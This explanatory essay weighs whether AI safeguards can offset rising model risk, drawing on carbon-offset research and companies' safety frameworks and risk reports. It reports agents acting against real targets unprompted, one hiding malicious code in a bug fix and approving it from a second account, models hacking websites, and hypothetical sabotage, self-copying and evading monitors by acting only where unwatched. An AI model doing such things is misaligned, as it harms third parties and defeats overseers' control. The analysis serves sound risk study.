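# Can added safety measures credibly offset the risk of more capable AI models?

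## What would it mean for a safeguard to offset a model's added risk?

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models that write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Each generation can do more than the one before, and some of the new abilities are dangerous. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment may also help someone make a pathogen, and a model that helps maintainers find flaws in their software can also help attackers. A company can withhold such a model, but companies usually add safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the harm the model can do, and then release it, arguing that the risk is now acceptable or no higher than before.

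Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company will not deploy its most capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Developers use several safeguards. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers, smaller programs that scan the traffic and block what looks harmful. They monitor use to catch offenders early, and open some abilities only to customers they trust. They also guard the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, because a thief who had the file could run the model without filters.

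Two passages from Anthropic illustrate the balance between added capability and safeguards in computer security. The company describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two models from 2026, as having the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any it had released. It wrote that breaking the safeguards on their predecessors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". How reassuring that is depends on how much more harm the newer models could do and how often people manage to break the safeguards, but neither passage includes any numbers.

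Gross risk is the expected harm from a model with no safeguards, calculated by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its size and adding the results. Companies approximate it by testing what the model can do. OpenAI runs its dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and treats the result as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. Residual risk is the expected harm left after the safeguards take effect. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world with only rival models. A model can have high residual risk but low marginal risk if its rivals are just as dangerous.

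### How a carbon credit works

Carbon markets have allowed a similar trade for decades, and researchers have measured the results. A carbon credit represents one metric ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The holder may count the credit against a ton of its own emissions. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which Germany must cut its emissions by 100 million tons and pays for a renewable energy plant in Cambodia that is expected to save 10 million. Germany then has to cut only 90 million tons itself.

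To earn carbon credits, a developer proposes a project, such as a wind farm or a protected forest, and estimates the baseline, which is what emissions would have been without it. The claimed reduction is the baseline minus the emissions with the project in place. An auditing firm checks the plan and later the results. A registry, which keeps the records, issues the credits, and a buyer acquires them. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* explains that when the buyer counts a credit towards a target, it "retires" the credit, and nobody can use it again. An airline can use credits to sell a flight as carbon-neutral even though the plane burned as much fuel as it would have without them.

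Engineers can measure the fuel a carbon-offset project uses, but they can't measure the baseline, because it describes what would have happened without the project. The people who estimate and check the baseline also tend to gain from a generous estimate. Project developers generally hire their own auditors, and registries earn a fee on each credit they issue, as Romm and colleagues point out.

Suppose a project sells carbon credits by paying a landowner not to fell a forest. If the owner would have left the forest standing anyway, the reduction lacks additionality. If the forest burns ten years after the credits are sold, that is a reversal. The timber company may also cut the same number of trees in the next valley, which is leakage, because the harm moves outside the boundary of the accounts. The buyer may emit more than it would have without the credits, which is a licensing effect. The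 usual outcome is over-crediting, which means counting a larger reduction than anyone achieved. In a 2024 meta-analysis that Romm and colleagues cite, fewer than one credit in six represented a real reduction.

All of this might also happen with AI. A company might take credit for refusal training that it would have done anyway to spare its customers embarrassment. A jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, might circulate a month after release. An attacker whom one company blocks might switch to another company's model. A developer might build something riskier because it trusts its filters. So far these are only suspicions, and the comparison with carbon could fail on any of them.

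### Three claims that sound alike

A company that defends a release by citing its overall effect on risk may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The abatement claim is that a model's safeguards lower that model's own risk. Whether this is true depends on how hard the filters are to get round, how fast the monitors catch offenders, and how well the company protects the weights. Anthropic's early policies relied on this claim. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". It was to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

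The marginal-risk claim, that a model adds little risk beyond what rivals' models already pose, can be true even of a model with no safeguards. If ten companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, but this does not reduce the danger from the ten together. Anthropic gave this reasoning a larger place when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that overall risk depends on several developers, so one careful company pausing alone might leave the world less safe by letting the least careful set the pace of development.

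A company making the offset claim concedes that some risk remains and argues that benefits elsewhere outweigh it. Anthropic now publishes periodic Risk Reports, in which it commits to explaining whether it believes the risks of its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Those benefits might be medical discoveries, or safety research that the company believes it could no longer do if it fell behind.

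All three claims can be true of the same release, and it is reasonable to make them together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review of *Anthropic Risk Report* for August 2026, credits the document for covering both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk given that everyone else exists. Problems arise when evidence for one claim is used to support another. For example, a filter that fails half the time is no more reliable because a rival has no filter, and using the model to cure a disease doesn't show that the filter works.

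### A filter on one's own chimney

Only the offset claim describes an offset in the strict sense, where the harm goes ahead and the person responsible points to a reduction or benefit elsewhere. A safeguard on the model itself is closer to abatement, like a filter on a factory's own chimney, which benefits the neighbours who would have breathed the soot.

Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether someone may do something that would be too risky on its own if they also do something that lowers risk by the same amount. They conclude that this is sometimes permissible, and illustrate why with an example they revisit in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* People in an upstream town go boating, and their motors discharge a toxin that endangers people downstream. Meg takes out her motorboat but runs a toxin extractor in the same river, which keeps the expected level of toxin the same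 as if she had stayed at home. Peg goes rowing. Greg takes out a motorboat but runs his extractor in a different river. Meg and Peg leave everyone downstream with the same chance of harm as before. Greg makes people on the different river safer but puts those downstream of his boat in more danger, and it is unclear how he could justify that to them.

A company that doesn't build the dangerous model is like Peg, who rows. One that releases it with safeguards good enough to keep expected harm from rising is in Meg's position, or a slightly better one, because safeguards act like a filter that stops the toxin before it reaches the water. A company that points to the diseases its model will help cure is in Greg's position at best, because Greg removes the same toxin, while the company offers a different kind of benefit.

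The philosopher Orri Stefansson objects that people who offset their carbon emissions still harm some people while sparing others, because the people harmed by a ton of emissions are not the people spared by a ton of removals. Barry and Cullity reply with an analogy. Someone is about to draw a numbered ball from a bag to decide who will suffer a harm, and you shake the bag. You have probably changed who suffers, but you haven't made anyone more likely to suffer, and Barry and Cullity think a complaint about recklessness concerns that likelihood. They allow this defence to people who pay to remove greenhouse gas from the air, if they buy enough removal at the right times, but not to people who pay others not to emit. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the difference between removing emissions and paying others not to emit matters this much.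 A similar question arises in AI, where a company may claim credit for other people's restraint by arguing that its presence at the frontier makes its rivals more careful.

Treating safeguards as abatement removes, or at least reduces, a concern from carbon markets about additionality, which is whether a reduction would have happened anyway. A filter cuts a factory's smoke even if the owner would have fitted it regardless. Additionality becomes a problem only when the owner uses the filter to justify pollution from something else, such as a second chimney.

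Abatement through safeguards still depends on an estimate. A factory can measure its emissions with a sensor in its chimney, but nobody can measure the catastrophes that a classifier prevented. The company has to judge what attackers would have done with the model without safeguards and how much of that the safeguards stop, and it makes this judgement while it stands to earn money from the release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards suffice, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The developer of a carbon project is in much the same position when it sets its own baseline.

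On Barry and Cullity's account, the probabilities that count are those the evidence supports, including evidence the agent could reasonably be expected to know about, so sincerity does not settle the matter either. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if the bullet was always going to miss. By the same reasoning, Meg imposes a risk if she has never tested her extractor, even if it works.

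### How good the safeguard has to be

Call the gross risk of a model G, and let e be the effectiveness of its safeguards, the share of expected harm that they prevent. The residual risk R is then:

R = G(1 − e)

Now the company builds a more capable model with a higher gross risk, G'. For the residual risk to stay where it was, the new effectiveness e' has to satisfy G'(1 − e') = G(1 − e), which gives:

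e' = 1 − (1 − e)G/G'

In a hypothetical example, an old model has a gross risk of 1 and safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm, leaving a residual risk of 0.10. A new model has a gross risk of 5. The old safeguards would leave it with a residual risk of 0.50, and bringing that back to 0.10 requires safeguards that prevent 98% of the harm. The share of harm that gets through must shrink by the same factor by which gross risk grew, in this case from 10% to 2%.

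Suppose the company believes it has reached 98% but the true figure is 93%. The new safeguards are still better than the old ones, but the residual risk is 5 × 0.07 = 0.35, three and a half times what it was. The company could therefore truthfully announce its best safeguards yet even though the risk had increased.

When safeguards must be highly effective, a much smaller mistake in estimating their effectiveness is enough to do damage. The table shows how effective they must be to offset various increases in gross risk, and the residual risk if the company's estimate is wrong by one percentage point.

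| Gross risk of the new model | Effectiveness needed to keep residual risk at 0.10 | Residual risk if true effectiveness is one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 98% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.20 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.10 |

In the bottom row, the new model with safeguards is more dangerous than the old model was without any. Residual risk depends on the share of harm that gets through, and that share is supposed to be tiny when effectiveness is near 100%, so even a small overestimate of effectiveness matters. If the claimed effectiveness is e, overestimating it by d raises residual risk by the fraction d/(1 − e). An overestimate of one percentage point therefore raises residual risk by 10% when claimed effectiveness is 90%, by 50% at 98%, and by 1,000% at 99.9%. Errors in gross risk matter less because they change residual risk only in proportion. If the new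 model's gross risk is 6 instead of 5, safeguards that are 98% effective leave a residual risk of 0.12 instead of 0.10.

Expected risk can also rise even when the safeguards will probably meet their target for e. Suppose a company is 90% confident that its safeguards prevent 99% of the harm, but sees a 10% chance that an undiscovered weakness limits them to 60%. Their expected effectiveness is 95.1%. With a gross risk of 5, the expected residual risk is about 0.25, well over double the old level, even though the company has a 90% chance of beating its 98% target.

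Errors of this size are easy to make because effectiveness in the formula is the share of harm prevented, while a company's tests can measure the share of requests blocked. If the 2% of requests that get through come from the most skilled attackers, they may account for far more than 2% of the harm. A filter also prevents no harm while it is off. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

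In their policies, the companies describe an acceptable level of risk and do not promise to keep risk constant. If the highest acceptable residual risk is C, the safeguards must remove at least a fraction 1 − C/G of the gross risk, G. A company that starts well below its ceiling can therefore accept somewhat less effective safeguards. With C at 0.20, the model in the example would need safeguards that remove 96% of the gross risk instead of 98%. The requirement still rises towards 100% as gross risk grows.

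Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a calculation of this form. For misalignment, roughly the danger that a model itself acts in ways that a reasonable and fully informed person would object to, the company multiplies the probability that the problem occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. The probability times the harm corresponds to G, and the unmitigated fraction to 1 − e. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the terms. Anthropic rates them in words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, summarises the rating of the unmitigated fraction as "low" for misalignment that the company already knows about and "somewhat low" for a pervasive kind that it might have missed. Most people would call both two per cent and seven per cent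 low, but in the worked example two per cent keeps the risk where it was and seven per cent multiplies it by three and a half.

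## How do AI companies count safeguards when they decide to deploy?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on safeguards to justify releasing models, but none of them sets a figure for e, the share of harm that the safeguards must prevent. Instead, each company follows a procedure set out in a published safety framework, which it can rewrite. Staff test a new model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company defined in advance. If the model crosses the threshold, it needs stronger safeguards, and a few senior people decide whether the proposed safeguards are sufficient.

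### What OpenAI requires at each threshold

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It tracks an ability only if the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm, the company can measure it, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

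OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of ability. A model reaches "High" when it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model, and must protect the weights during development. A model reaches "Critical" when it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen. OpenAI has not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough at that level, and its rule is to "halt further development" until it has.

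This weakens the comparison with carbon credits. A company that wants to emit more can always look for another credit to buy, whereas OpenAI has named a level of danger, Critical, at which none of its current safeguards would count. But the rule applies only once OpenAI has decided that a model is at that level.

For a model at the High capability level, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends the level and type of safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decision. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm numerically but doesn't specify how low its probability must be. Two careful members of the group could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree on whether a one-in-a-thousand chance per year is low enough.

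OpenAI also said in 2025 that this had mattered less before because even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or hacking. In the notation used earlier, the case for release depended on the gross risk, G, being small, so a mistake about e would have done little harm, but the case for releasing a model above the High threshold depends on e.

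### Anthropic asks for a strong argument

According to GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policies matched each level of capability with a fixed package of measures called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The current policy, version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists four capability thresholds and two sets of measures for each. Anthropic plans to take the first set regardless of what its rivals do. It recommends the second set for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" those measures on its own.

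Anthropic's recommended standard is a "strong argument". For example, if a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The argument has to cover theft of the model's weights as well as ordinary use. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in advance which tests will settle the matter, and it admits that, as a result, companies may differ widely on what counts as a good argument. It would prefer outside bodies to judge.

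Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is more concrete. It will keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it built to screen conversations for weapons-related content, along with access controls, paid searches for jailbreaks and a list of security measures. This gives outsiders something to check, but it ties the minimum to an earlier product, and a fixed minimum does not keep risk constant as models improve. Anthropic expects to meet the industry-wide standard for this threshold continuously, which would require it to improve the safeguards, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

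The table sets the main thresholds side by side.

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help to a novice. Misuse safeguards before release, plus security controls. | Significant help to people with basic technical training. Protections at least as strong as today's. |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process itself. Halt development until a standard exists. | Can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Today's protections, extended to more uses. |
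| Hacking | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Misuse safeguards, security, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. | No threshold. |
| Automated AI research | High: like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Security controls. | Could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress. Stronger security, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests and jailbreak hunting. |

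Anthropic's fourth threshold concerns misaligned models in high-stakes settings, where staff rely on a model heavily enough that it could plausibly carry out sabotage. To address this danger, OpenAI asks for a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model already rated High in some category can also work for long periods without direction.

Anthropic's own specialists draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the management. Both must approve in advance only if the case for deployment relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose.

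Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, usually in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by late June 2026, about seven weeks before the Risk Report that covered Mythos 5 in full. The company can therefore decide to deploy a model well before it assesses the combined risks of all the models it has running.

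Models used only inside the company go through a quicker check. Before Anthropic's staff began using Model 2, an unreleased system, the review consisted mostly of discussions among key people and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomes the fact that there was a review, and the decision to use Model 2 first in places with better controls, but argues that the main review should come before wide internal use because that use may pose the greatest danger. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

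### Who says that a model has crossed the line

These requirements take effect only when someone rules that a model has reached a threshold, and that ruling has become harder to make. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained why Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, treating the model as if it might have crossed the threshold. This was a cautious way to handle the doubt, and it required the company to write a report but not to delay the release.

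METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had in July. METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low. But Anthropic had judged that they had not crossed its early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and METR found it plausible that they already had.

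Anthropic's own evidence included CoBench, which tests whether a model can diagnose the root causes of research problems that the company's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 fell short of the threshold by that measure, but the threshold also has a second part, a doubling of the pace of progress, which a company could reach well before it can do without its researchers. This part is much harder to assess because it is difficult to tell how much of a speed-up comes from AI rather than from more staff or computing power.

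The thresholds also change. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons in May. Mowshowitz worries that the new biological wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help. He expects the company would find a way to change a threshold if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it hadn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. But thresholds applied this way give outsiders little to hold a company to, because the decision depends on the company's sense of the danger at the time.

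The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework takes a similar approach. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body within the company then decides whether to accept that argument.

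Lily Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, and most had not specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but version 3.4 has no numerical limit on risk.

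The companies use numbers for capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for replacing researchers allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the people. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. These figures help the companies decide when a safeguard is necessary, but they have no similarly exact figure to help them decide whether it is good enough. As the earlier arithmetic showed, once gross risk is high, a small error in that second judgment does the most damage.

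### One model, two releases

In mid-2026 Anthropic released one new language model in what it calls "two configurations", Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 went only to invited users. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post aimed at security specialists, says that the weights are identical and the difference is that Fable 5's classifiers block more. Anthropic's tests before release had found a large increase in the model's ability to attack computer systems, and the company held it back from the public until the Fable 5 safeguards were ready.

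Both releases use the same weights, so without safeguards the model could do the same things in either. Anthropic relies on restricted access for the private release and on classifiers for the public one. Suppose one user in 100,000 would try to cause serious harm. The expected number of attackers would be 0.01 among 1,000 invited users and 1,000 among 100 million members of the public. For the public release to be no more dangerous than the private one, classifiers would have to stop 99.999% of the attackers whom the private version would have let through. The true figure depends on how well Anthropic vets the people it invites and on how skilled the attackers are in each group. Anthropic claims only that the risk from each release is acceptable, not that the two are equally safe.

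A late-July experiment gave some idea of what the classifiers have to prevent. According to the same blog post, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with their normal safeguards removed and with access to the internet. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets on their own initiative, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to approve the change. The experiment is evidence about G because it shows what can happen when the safeguards are off, but it doesn't measure how well Fable 5's classifiers work.

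Fable 5's safeguards block whole fields of work, so they are partly a way of withholding an ability. If the classifier works, a member of the public who asks for help with dangerous biology is in the same position as if Anthropic had never built that part of the model. In Barry and Cullity's river example, this is closer to rowing than to running a motorboat with an extractor, at least for the blocked tasks. Legitimate biologists and security researchers lose the help too, which gives the company a reason to narrow the blocks over time. Anthropic also restricts Fable 5's help with building frontier language models, and it reported in an edition of the system card that it had since changed the nature of those restrictions.

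Classifiers don't prevent theft of the weights, so both releases depend on the same security. Anthropic designed its protections to withstand criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It says they do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown ways into its systems, and that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against them.

An attacker can also copy some of the model's skill without stealing the model, by training another model on thousands of its answers. This is called distillation. To make it harder, Anthropic has a smaller model rewrite some of the text that Fable 5 produces between steps of a task. Anthropic tested this defence by training other models on transcripts and measuring how much they improved. The defence clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. This is one of the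 few places where Anthropic compared results with and without a safeguard, although it measured a step towards harm rather than harm itself. It called the defence "not yet highly robust" against people who set out to get round it.

Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold back Mythos 5, its most conspicuous release decision of the year. The policy has thresholds for four dangers, and hacking is not among them. Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a danger its rules did not cover, but it had no published standard for judging whether Fable 5's cyber safeguards were good enough for public release. OpenAI's framework does have a threshold for hacking, though it does not define its test for safeguards, "sufficiently minimize".

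### The formula for misalignment

Anthropic has written out how the parts of its argument about misalignment fit together. Its *Risk Report* (2026) treats the total risk as the catastrophic harm expected, after mitigation, from misaligned computations in the models it covers, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2. A computation can count as misaligned even if the output doesn't reveal it, as when a model schemes while writing a harmless-looking answer.

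The company splits the total, T, into three parts:

T = N + O + D

N is the risk that misalignment arises by itself in training and leads to catastrophe through one of eight pathways. O is the same risk through any other pathway, and D is the risk from misalignment that a person or an AI system deliberately engineers. The eight pathways include doing safety research badly without admitting it, sabotaging particular pieces of it, planting back doors in code, and poisoning the training data of later models. A model might also copy itself to computers outside the company, keep a hidden copy running inside the company, or undermine the work of other AI developers or major governments.

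Anthropic then divides N by what it knows and how widely the problem would show. Known misalignment is a type that the company has reason to believe exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across many kinds of input, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each of these the risk is the three-part product already described:

risk = p × h × u

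Here p is the probability, h the expected harm and u the unmitigated fraction, or 1 − e. Anthropic's ratings are as follows.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability (p) | Harm if it occurs (h) | Unmitigated fraction (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

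For known misalignment, the argument rests on the harm being small. Anthropic has seen its models misbehave, but mostly while trying too hard to finish a task. For pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on the probability p, because Anthropic doesn't rate the harm and is only moderately confident that it could limit it. Even a very low probability can leave a large expected harm if the event is bad enough, so the missing rating matters most for this kind of misalignment.

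Different safeguards reduce different terms in the formula. Monitoring, sandboxes and blocked commands reduce u, training meant to make the model well-behaved reduces p, and limits on what staff let the model access reduce h. When monitoring finds nothing alarming, Anthropic also takes that as evidence that p is low.

If the monitors are weaker than the company thinks, both factors are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose Anthropic believed that p was 1% and u was 20%, when the true values were 5% and 60%. Each mistake might look tolerable alone, but together they would make the true risk fifteen times the estimate. Mowshowitz similarly objects to the rating for pervasive misalignment, arguing that such a problem would already have got past every check, so there is little reason to expect the company to catch it in time to limit the damage.

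The formula also does not determine the final rating. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported "very low". This is a sensible precaution, but Mowshowitz points out that the total should not have been "very low" anyway, because Anthropic rates one part of the sum, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment (D), as "low" on its own. Without definitions of these words, nobody can say how serious the mistake is. In June, Anthropic had corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which gave the alignment risk as "low" where the body of the document had "very low". If the two ratings had been 1% and 0.1%, readers would have known that the summary was wrong by a factor of ten.

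Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also from METR, leaned towards agreeing that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training. If they are right, the rating is low more because G is small than because e is high, and it may not stay low as the models improve.

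### What rests on the models being unable to hide

The first of the report's eight numbered claims is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". By covert capabilities, Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the checks it uses to evaluate models and limit what they do. A model with strong ones could plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its written reasoning, or behave badly only when nobody was watching.

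Claim 1 does not appear as a factor in the formula, but five of the other seven claims depend on it. Claim 2, that known misalignment does little harm, depends on the company having seen the worst of it. Claims 3 and 4, on the two unknown kinds, are based on treating the lack of alarming evidence as a sign that there is little to find. Claims 5 and 6 are about mitigation, which usually begins when someone notices the problem. Only the last two claims, that the eight pathways are enough to consider and that engineered misalignment is a low risk, have mostly separate support. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

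Part of Claim 5 shows how the dependence works. A model that wanted to do serious but reversible damage would probably have to try many times, Anthropic argues. Many of those attempts would fall where the company monitors, it would probably detect at least one, and it could then act. If the monitors catch each attempt with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one in n attempts is:

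1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance of detecting any one attempt, is 25%, the chance of detecting at least one of ten attempts is 94%, but it falls to 2% if q is 0.2%. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't know where the monitors are. A model with strong covert capabilities could act only where there is no monitoring, and even a hundred attempts might then go undetected. Some kinds of harm are irreversible and take only one successful attempt. For these, Anthropic relies on a separate argument that it would detect and contain a model that had copied itself or was running in secret.

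Most of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which the models did poorly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving incriminating steps out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but expects it to become less so. He objects that these tests can't distinguish a model that lacks these abilities from one that recognizes the test and hides them. Anthropic has some evidence from inside the models suggesting that they aren't hiding abilities, but it lists its own uncertainty about covert abilities as a limitation.

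A company can safely rely on a model's inability to hide misbehavior only if someone is checking for it. Mowshowitz notes that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three cases they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records.

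## Against what baseline are risks and reductions measured?

A company that says a safeguard has cut a risk, or that a new model adds little to it, is comparing the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Carbon markets depend on the same kind of comparison, and economists have found ways to check it afterwards. Much of their work tests credits for additionality, which means that the emissions reductions would not have happened without the credits.

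### Wind farms that needed no help

The United Nations' Clean Development Mechanism, which dates from the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, is the world's largest carbon offset programme. The developer of an Indian wind farm could apply for credits and sell them to polluters in industrialised countries, who could then emit more. To qualify, the developer had to show that the farm's expected rate of return fell short of a benchmark without the credits and exceeded it with them. Developers supplied these figures, and the officials who judged the applications often could not verify them.

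Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested the results without estimating anyone's profits by comparing wind farms from the same state and year, some with credits and some without. If a farm with credits had more capacity, a windier site and a shorter distance to the grid than a farm without them, it must have looked like the better investment. Since the worse farm was built without credits, the better one very likely would have been too.

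In 2011, for example, one developer completed a 91.8-megawatt farm with credits at Jangi, in Gujarat, and another completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits ten miles away, at Surajbari. Calel and colleagues estimated that the smaller farm would deliver about 5% less power per megawatt installed. It was also three miles farther from the nearest substation.

Calel and colleagues had data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, of which 476 had registered for credits. Of the registered farms, 257 beat an unsubsidised farm on all three counts, and they accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. These figures are minimums, because the test misses a farm that needed no help unless a worse one was built in the same state and year. If polluters used all the credits from those 257 farms to emit more, they added 28 million tons of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere. A lottery would have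 given fewer credits to such farms than the officials did. The researchers attribute this partly to the Indian authorities, who wanted projects that contributed most to national development and so often favoured large farms in good locations.

The method could mislead if the better farms faced an obstacle missing from the data. Calel and colleagues repeated the comparison within villages and within turbine manufacturers, among other checks, and concluded that only an implausibly well-hidden obstacle could overturn the result. The other credits might have done more good than their face value, for instance by encouraging further wind farms. To make up for the wasted credits, each of the rest would have had to cut emissions by 2.12 tons instead of one. The farms that earned them would then have to be responsible for half of all the wind power India built outside the programme. Calel and colleagues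 leave this open as a theoretical possibility.

### Are offsets held to a double standard?

The law professors Salzman and Weisbach (2024) reply in *The Additionality Double Standard* that every subsidy has this problem. A tax credit for low-income housing has helped finance about three million American homes since 1986. Developers would have built some of them anyway, but nobody has to prove which. Medicare pays for the care of many older people who would otherwise have bought insurance. Tax specialists call paying for what would have happened anyway "buying the base". Governments usually tolerate the waste or rely on a rough proxy, such as an income limit. Only a few programmes, such as unemployment insurance, require proof in each case.

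When Salzman and Weisbach put this to carbon market experts, the experts objected that offsets were different, because a worthless offset lets a polluter break a promise, while a wasted subsidy only costs money. Salzman and Weisbach think that difference is a matter of framing. The housing programme also issues a fixed number of credits, so when a credit goes to a home that would have existed anyway, some family goes without the home that credit was meant to pay for.

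They are right that proof is equally hard in both cases, but the consequences differ. A wasted housing credit leaves the country with as many homes as it would have had without the programme, whereas a wasted carbon credit leaves the atmosphere worse off, because the buyer uses it to justify emitting an extra ton. Calel and colleagues draw the same distinction. Salzman and Weisbach come closest to a real parallel when they imagine a developer who gentrifies a poor neighbourhood and claims to have made up for it with subsidised homes. If those homes would have been built anyway, the credit has excused the harm without offsetting it.

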